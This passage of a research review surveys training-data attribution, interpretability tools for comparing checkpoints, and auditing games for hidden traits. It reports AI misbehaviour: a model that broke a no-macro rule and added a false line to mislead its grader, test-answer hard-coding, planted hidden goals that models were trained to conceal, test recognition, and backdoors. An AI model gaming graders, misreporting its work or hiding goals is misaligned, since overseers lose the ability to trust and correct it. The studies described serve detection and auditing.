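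Their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.97 without needing the curvature matrix. It works backwards through the run from the last training step, calculating how extra weight on each step's examples would have changed the final loss. This requires the batches of data and the model's state at every step, which the software can reload or recompute. For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training did. At that rate, explaining 1,000 of Olmo 3's answers would cost at least $8 billion.

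In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. They trace weighted mixtures of outputs and estimate the individual influences from the results. Their estimates beat the alternatives they tested for the same amount of computation, but their language model had only 92 million parameters.

Long training runs are a more basic obstacle. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10^53 over the run, and the calculation overflowed for 44.7% of the blocks of training text. Capping the gradient prevented the overflow, but MAGIC then scored only about 0.2.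 It scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps on a model with 152 million parameters. Olmo 3's pretraining, by comparison, had almost 700,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues also compared runs that used the same blocks of text but different random seeds or settings. How much a block mattered in one run was almost unrelated to how much it mattered in another, with correlations of at most 0.09. The effects of whole kinds of data were much more consistent. When they removed the worked arithmetic examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. An investigator may therefore be able to say that worked examples taught a model arithmetic, but not which ones.

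Rough approximations can still help to choose which data to remove. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered that share to about 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. Removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They retrained 12 times for each comparison, so these differences are unlikely to be due to luck. This test is easier than the one EK-FAC failed, because removing a fifth of the data chosen by score has a bigger effect than removing a random 1%.

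Even a rough gradient method has to process every training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a simple alternative that trains one copy of the model slightly towards an output and another slightly away from it, then finds the training examples whose losses differ most between the two. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so computing two losses for every example in the corpus would still take about two-thirds of the computation used for pretraining.

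### Finding the same words in the corpus

Searching the training data for text takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. Checking an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

The tool is fast because its developers built an index in advance that lists every position in the corpus alphabetically by the words that follow it. The tool can find a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions by halving this list about 42 times. For each point in the answer, it looks up the longest passage starting there that also appears in the corpus. It keeps the passages least likely to match by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole answer.

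In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found web pages with the same words. A user can check whether those pages are reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of the answer. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of pages that phrase it differently, so removing the matching pages might not change the answer.

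Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace struggled to find the origin of longer pieces of code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many unrelated files share.

### Harmful answers traced to preference data

The best example of attribution leading to a repair comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, which studied a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. During the preference stage of training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, OLMo 2 7B became more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor both before and after this stage. When the request included "no more than 50 words",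 it refused every time before the stage but complied in 95% of attempts afterwards.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's researchers found the data responsible by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For 150 requests that the model had started to comply with, they subtracted the activations for the old refusals from those for the new harmful answers, then averaged the differences to get a direction for the change in behaviour. They then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer in each of the 378,000 training pairs. Pairs whose difference pointed in a similar direction ranked highest.

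The top pairs were mostly crude or explicit requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference stage. On 120 new prompts, harmful answers fell by 63%. The model did no worse at mathematics or following instructions, but it became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs, instead of removing them, reduced harmful answers by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

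The most effective method was to remove every pair that included an answer from any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the data. This reduced harmful answers by 84%. However, if the 20 models had contributed equally, it would have discarded more than a third of the pairs. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four, so the result doesn't clearly identify four models as the cause.

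Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge that scored the answers for toxicity. Both alternatives removed less of the behaviour at 30,000 pairs but did better at the smallest number tested. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests, in which the researchers generated and scored about 3.2 million answers.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, give absolute rates for a simpler case in which they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, trained on the mixture and got misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained:

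| How they chose the examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Similar change in activations | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 2.7% |
| AI judge reading each example | 0% |

The AI judge did best because the bad advice was easy to recognise, and 97% of the examples it removed were bad advice. Attribution is more useful when nobody can tell what to remove by reading the data.

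### Grouping data by concept

A list of influential examples can mislead if the examples share only an incidental feature with the output. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises this problem for pretraining data. If someone asks why a model gave bad legal advice in French, for instance, the highest-scoring documents might have only the language in common with that advice.

Kowal and colleagues address this by measuring influence on a concept instead of a particular answer. They replace the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of an activation pattern that represents a concept such as "evil" or sycophancy. They also tested a shortcut that only checks how strongly each training example activates the pattern. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and was about as good at choosing data to remove in many of their tests. But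 it can give high scores to examples that would teach the model little because they resemble what it already writes.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for problems before training. They run preference data through a model, break the model's activations down into recognisable concepts, and test which concepts separate the accepted answers from the rejected ones. Training will probably strengthen those concepts. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned.

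The analysis covered about 260,000 pairs and turned up a group of requests for resources on sensitive topics. After training on the data, the model gave many more links in reply to such requests, and almost all were made up. The available changes to the data and training only partly reduced the invented links. Another group contained fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a topic few people would have thought to test for.

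The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) says Goodfire succeeded partly because Ai2 had released the preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for Olmo 3. An outsider with only the finished model could have measured the harmful answers but couldn't have searched the pairs or repeated the training. Outsiders also have reason to be wary of an attribution result that a company chooses to publish. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

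### When there is no small set of examples to remove

Removing data worked best where a limited part of it caused most of the behaviour. Often the cause is spread across much more of the data. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as the whole dataset. Even a perfect ranking would therefore help little unless the team removed nearly all of the bad advice.

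Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a harder case in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. When they told the model that its correct answers to factual questions were wrong, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's activation method ranked highest didn't reduce the behaviour. Training on a random 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the data, was enough to produce it in full.

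They did trace the cause to how the developers had made the data. For about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the accepted answers and a small one had written the rejected answers. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, but when Blank and colleagues swapped the accepted and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. As in subliminal learning, the trait passed through text that showed no sign of it. A record of which model wrote which answers would have been more useful to an investigator than the answers.

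When a model is trained in several stages, an investigator may also search data from the wrong stage. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. The only clear exception was refusing harmful requests. When they removed bold formatting from every training example, the model still used bold as often as before. Training only on coding problems still brought out most of the habits.

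Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model what a chatbot sounds like, and that fine-tuning on almost any data formatted as a conversation makes it sound like one. The coding result fits this explanation, but they haven't confirmed it. They also fine-tuned on a much smaller scale than usual, using 1% of the usual data and training only a small set of added parameters. If they are right, tracing such a habit means searching the data from every earlier stage, including the training data of any other models that wrote some of it.

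Reinforcement learning makes even the original question less clear. Each episode changes the model that produces the later ones, so without the episodes in *S*, the rest of *D* would have been different too. Someone can still ask which recorded episodes pushed the model towards a behaviour, but only if the developer kept those episodes and their scores, because a rerun would produce different ones. Storing the text is affordable, since ten trillion tokens would take up about 40 terabytes. Goodfire lists reinforcement learning among the stages it still has to cover.

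## Reading a model's internals across checkpoints

An investigator who doesn't have the training data may still have the finished model and some checkpoints from earlier in the run. Running the same text through two checkpoints and comparing their internal activations can show what training changed, but the activations are millions of unlabelled numbers and are hard to interpret.

### Activations and features

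A model's parameters stay the same while it answers a question, but its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, depend on the text. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 36 layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers. That makes about 147,000 numbers per token, not counting the ones computed inside each layer.

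Interpretability researchers try to break these lists down into features, meaningful parts such as "this text is in French" or "the user sounds upset". A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number, multiplies a fixed list by it, and adds the result to the running total. Neurons are the obvious place to look for features, but some seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous one, in an image model, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

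The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two numbers can hold three concepts:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one of the three concepts is present at a time, it can be identified from the two numbers together. But the first number alone responds to all three.

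A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these patterns. It rewrites each activation *h* as a sum:

*h* ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + …

Each *d* is one feature's pattern, taken from a dictionary of many thousands, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps the sum close to *h* and penalises large values of *f*, so that only a few features are active at once. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the passages where it is most active and guesses what they have in common. Sparse autoencoders can score well on common measures even on a network with random, untrained parameters, so a good score doesn't prove that the model learned the features.

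### One dictionary for two checkpoints

Comparing the internals of two models or checkpoints is called model diffing. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint makes this hard, because the two dictionaries will divide up the same concepts differently. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both checkpoints.

Software runs the same text through checkpoints A and B and records their activations at the same token and layer. The crosscoder reads both activations and computes one set of strengths *f*. Each feature has two patterns, *a* for rebuilding A's activation and *b* for rebuilding B's. The loss is

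(error for A)² + (error for B)² + *λ* × sum of *f* × (length of *a* + length of *b*)

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. After training, researchers compare the two lengths for each feature:

B's share = length of *b* / (length of *a* + length of *b*)

A share near 0.5 means the feature is about equally strong in both checkpoints. A share near 1 may mean that training between A and B added the feature, and a share near 0 may mean that training removed it. The researchers then read the passages where the feature is active. They can also add or remove the feature's pattern while B generates text, to see whether B's behaviour changes.

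The penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature's true length is 0.2 in A and 1 in B, its strength is always 1 when active, and *λ* is 0.4. For each checkpoint, the crosscoder chooses the length *x* that minimises

(true length − *x*)² + 0.4 × *x*

The best choice is the true length minus 0.2, which gives 0.8 for B and 0 for A. B's share is then 1, although A already had the feature at a fifth of B's strength.

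A shared concept can also end up as two dictionary entries, each of which seems to belong to only one checkpoint. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one entry with two patterns of length 1 as for two entries with one such pattern each. Minder, Dumas and colleagues described both problems in 2025 after comparing a base model with its chat version. They got more reliable results by replacing the penalty with a limit on how many entries could be active at once. A split concept takes up two of those active entries, so training favours a single shared one.

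Even a real difference may have little effect on what the model does. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for features in two open models whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. Some features were associated only with wrong answers. The differences were statistically significant, but suppressing most of these features barely changed the models' accuracy.

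A crosscoder can also miss a change if nothing in the comparison text triggers it. For example, comparing checkpoints on ordinary web pages may not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so each neuron in the new model has an obvious counterpart in the old one, and researchers can compare the two neurons without a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* with models that had backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits from subliminal learning. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining.

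They also studied models after "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who saw only the lower test scores could easily have concluded that it was gone.

### Finding when a feature appeared

A crosscoder can cover more than two checkpoints by giving each feature one pattern per checkpoint. If the lengths of a feature's patterns at six checkpoints are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the model mostly learned the feature between the third and fourth checkpoints.

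In 2025, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained crosscoders on sets of three pretraining checkpoints from open models. They found language-related features that emerged, persisted or disappeared, and estimated when each one began to matter for the model's performance. The same year, Ge, Shu and colleagues followed features across many more checkpoints. They found that most features began to form around a particular point in pretraining, and that more complex ones came later. Both groups worked with models far smaller than frontier models.

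Cammarata followed individual neurons during training and describes them as growing offshoots, like tree branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Knowing when a trait appeared also narrows the search for its cause. Goodfire could focus on OLMo 2's preference data because the harmful answers became common only during preference training.

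Developers can afford to save checkpoints. Saving the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model 386 times, the number of training states in SwaFlow, would take about 25 terabytes, at 64 gigabytes per checkpoint. Resuming training from these checkpoints also requires the optimizer's state, which can take up several times as much space as the parameters.

If a trait appears once and stays, a binary search over 386 checkpoints takes about nine tests to find the two consecutive checkpoints between which it appeared. A trait that comes and goes could require testing every checkpoint.

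The gap between checkpoints may still cover a lot of training. SwaFlow's states are 20 billion tokens apart, which would be 2,500 steps at Olmo 3's batch size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning run, significant misalignment appeared within 35 steps. Checkpoints 2,500 steps apart could show that a similar change had happened, but not how it developed.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

When the fine-tuning data is narrow, a much simpler comparison can reveal its subject. In a second study in 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the first few tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences. When they converted the average difference into words, many concerned the subject of the fine-tuning data. When they added the difference to the model's activations as it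 wrote, the model produced text resembling that data.

Averaging across texts makes even a slight trace visible, because random differences mostly cancel out while a shift common to all of them remains. Such a shift is probably a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, training doesn't penalize the model for a constant bias towards baking. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces.

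This has led to a dispute about whether such experiments are realistic. Researchers often deliberately train a trait into a model and then test whether their tools can find it. If narrow fine-tuning leaves such obvious traces, the tools will look better in these tests than they would on a model that acquired the same trait during broad post-training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues raised this concern themselves, and it seems justified for frontier runs. But developers also fine-tune models on small, specialised datasets for particular customers, and the method might work well on those models.

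### Turning activations into text

Features and activation differences still need someone to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the result is close to the original. The score is

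1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The wrong title still indicates the right subject, so it can help the reconstructor.

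*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The researchers split the descriptions into separate claims and had another model check each claim against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one text, a performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's description gave three other names.

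The descriptions still contained a lot of information. A model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It also correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features such as topic and grammar. The error rates may also count some correct claims as errors, because a statement about what the model expects next can be correct without support in the text so far.

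When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. A better reconstruction score did not bring more accurate claims in either case, yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that people judge NLAs mainly by this score.

An NLA's descriptions can also depend on how its training starts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes NLAs that were first trained on deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but some gave less plausible descriptions.

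There are some partial remedies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a judge could verify. The reward made claims more accurate when used only in a short final stage of training, but mostly made the descriptions vague when used throughout.

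NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they generate hundreds of tokens per activation, which makes them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. At 300 tokens per activation, covering a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing them together. Averaging 256 at a time would cut the total to about 120,000. This made it harder to recover a secret word that was clearest at a single token, but it made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

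Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses one fixed calculation per layer to list words for the concepts in an activation. Their version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

Despite their errors, NLAs have revealed things that transcripts didn't show. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". A careful reader could have noticed that the line was false, but the model's output didn't mention a grader, while the NLA's descriptions described the line as a way to mislead one.

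NLAs also suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The exact percentages depend on arbitrary choices, such as how many tokens the researchers sample, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons, which is what someone studying checkpoints needs.

But comparing checkpoints this way adds uncertainty, because an NLA trained on one checkpoint may describe another inaccurately. Training a new NLA for each checkpoint would take a lot of computation. Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA for Qwen3-8B generated about a million descriptions during reinforcement learning, so doing the same for 386 checkpoints would require almost 400 million descriptions. The new NLAs could also differ for reasons unrelated to the checkpoints. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an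 NLA on a model with a hidden trait, mentions of the trait spiked halfway through the NLA's training, and they don't know why.

### How much of a network people can understand

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating activations into text has worked better than seeking a complete explanation. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

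*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and testing whether the solutions work.

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make the more basic criticism that interpretability researchers treat abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were real things. The false differences that crosscoders produce show that this can happen, but some experimental results are hard to explain as artefacts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description of Claude planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit" so that the plan was to end with "mouse". They converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common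 endings.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is much more optimistic about understanding networks directly. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable with better tools. In a preliminary audit of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

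Anthropic's research partly supports this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them active. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the model more likely to write "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

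In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions can predict what neurons do. A model that read only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they thought could be repaired.

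They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Explaining a large model's next word may therefore involve far more neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

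If Cammarata is right, comparing checkpoints should become much easier, because researchers could follow the same neurons through a whole run without first training a dictionary. They would still have to find out why a neuron changed.

### From a change to its cause

NLAs seem to be weak tools for answering "why" questions, even about a single answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then removed the hint to see which of its wrong answers changed. Early in the NLA's training, its descriptions became more useful for identifying the answers that changed, but further training and better designs didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues found that several such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting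 whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

To explain a training run, an investigator has to know what the model would have done after different training. The model's activations seem unlikely to contain that, but they can suggest where to look. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the question mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

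The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English, so researchers suspected that some of the fine-tuning data paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such examples.

This is strong evidence about the cause, though proving it would require retraining without those examples. The researchers also needed access to the data to find it. The activations alone could have shown that the model was treating English speakers as foreign, but couldn't have confirmed where it had learned to do so. Even the data wouldn't show which step of the company's process had left the answers untranslated, or why nobody noticed before training.

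## Audits that search a finished model for hidden traits

Auditors often search a finished model for habits or goals that nobody has reported, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country. The investigation into Claude's language switching, by contrast, began with behaviour people had already noticed.

It's hard to know how well audits work, because nobody has a full list of a real model's traits to compare the findings with. Researchers therefore test audits with auditing games, in which one team trains a trait into a model and auditors who don't know the trait try to find it. Depending on the rules, the auditors may talk to the model, examine its internals or search its training data. The first team knows the trait, so it can score the auditors' findings. Some games also include harmless models to test for false alarms.

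### The 2025 game

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which grade responses by predicting people's preferences.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats most of it on a Llama model. First, the model trained on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on most of these biases and to hide why. The researchers left a few biases out of this later training to test whether the model had learned the general goal or only separate habits. The Llama replica acted on the omitted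 biases too, as expected of a model that had learned the general goal. One of the 52 biases was against answers that admit to flaws in training, so hiding the goal also helped the model pursue it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four human teams found the goal. Some trick prompts worked on the model because they avoided its usual role as the assistant. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. At these rates, an auditor needs about 250 samples of the first prompt, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer.

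Some interpretability tools also helped auditors win, but according to Anthropic, they did so by leading auditors to the training data that had given the model its goal. Auditors without access to that data would have learned much less from the tools.

Both trick prompts almost always failed after Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replica not to confess. A general-purpose sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active when the replica acted on its biases, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But the same feature was active on chemistry and machine learning text, and nobody ran an auditing game to test whether auditors would work out what it meant.

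### Agents as auditors

Human auditors know the answer after playing an auditing game once, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly with different tools and compare the results. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the Haiku model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the model's hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

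In 2026, Anthropic repeated the game with NLAs, which turn activations into text. Agents with NLAs found the goal between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These agents used a different model and software from the 2025 ones, so the figures aren't comparable between years.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search everything. The made-up documents were in the pretraining data, but the agents generally expected the fault to come from post-training, so they mostly searched the post-training data when they had it.

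In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for broader searches. A person writes a short instruction, for example to test whether a model will cooperate with a harmful request. An auditor model turns this into a simulated conversation, often with invented users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

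### 56 models with planted traits

Judging which auditing tools work requires more than one model, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 for AuditBench. They chose 14 traits, including opposition to AI regulation and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each trait into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the trait. The models often disclosed their traits when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. Combining the traits with both pairs of methods gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In models trained on documents, the stronger method cut disclosure from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%, according to the researchers' summary.

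The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Several of the tools were trick prompts that made the model continue plain text, write the user's next message or carry on from opening words someone else had chosen. In the automated versions, a second model wrote many such prompts and ran them all.

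| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the trait |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Trick prompts, written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Opening words, automated | 51.6% |
| User's next message, automated | 53.2% |
| Plain text, automated | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals helped only with some of the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their trait from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. When such models had the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and on those no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models is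 most like one that picked up a bad trait by accident.

In the 2025 game, by contrast, internals and training data were much more useful than conversation. AuditBench had no tool for searching the training data, and its agent only had to name a behaviour, which often shows up in conversation, whereas the auditor in the 2025 game had to explain why dozens of odd behaviours went together. NLAs helped agents with that explanation but didn't help them find significantly more of the behaviours. So an auditor can learn a lot about what a model does by talking to it, but probably needs more access to find out why.

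### Good tools that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help the agent, sometimes because the agent didn't use it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text prompts, the agent never tried one.

Tools other than chat distracted the auditing agents. Agents that read results from one such tool, Petri, questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up on topics from Petri's results, such as self-preservation. With Petri, agents recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But they recognised a trait involving animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

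Agents also misread evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, might have connected these features to the cheating.

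Running the same audit more times doesn't fix this, because success depended heavily on the trait. If every run with chat alone had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would find the trait at least once 99.9% of the time. But in one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone found the trait in one of 16 runs, while the automated plain-text prompts found it in 15.

### Training a model to describe itself

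Auditors can also try to make a model's description of itself more reliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known traits. They then trained one small set of extra parameters that made each copy describe its trait when asked. An auditor can add the same parameters to a new fine-tuned version of that model and ask what it has learned.

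With this tool, an agent succeeded in 59% of runs on an earlier version of AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The tool also identified the hidden trait in 57.8% of attempts on models that someone had secretly fine-tuned to obey encrypted harmful requests, though it never mentioned the encryption. A person reading that fine-tuning data might have seen nothing wrong, because all of it was either harmless or encrypted.

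On the Llama replica from the 2025 game, the method brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never the goal behind them. It also worked less well on traits the starting model already had. The model described such a trait in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when Shenoy and colleagues added the trait after training the extra parameters. So the method seems better suited to checking many fine-tuned variants of one model than to auditing the model they all came from.

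### A game the auditors lost

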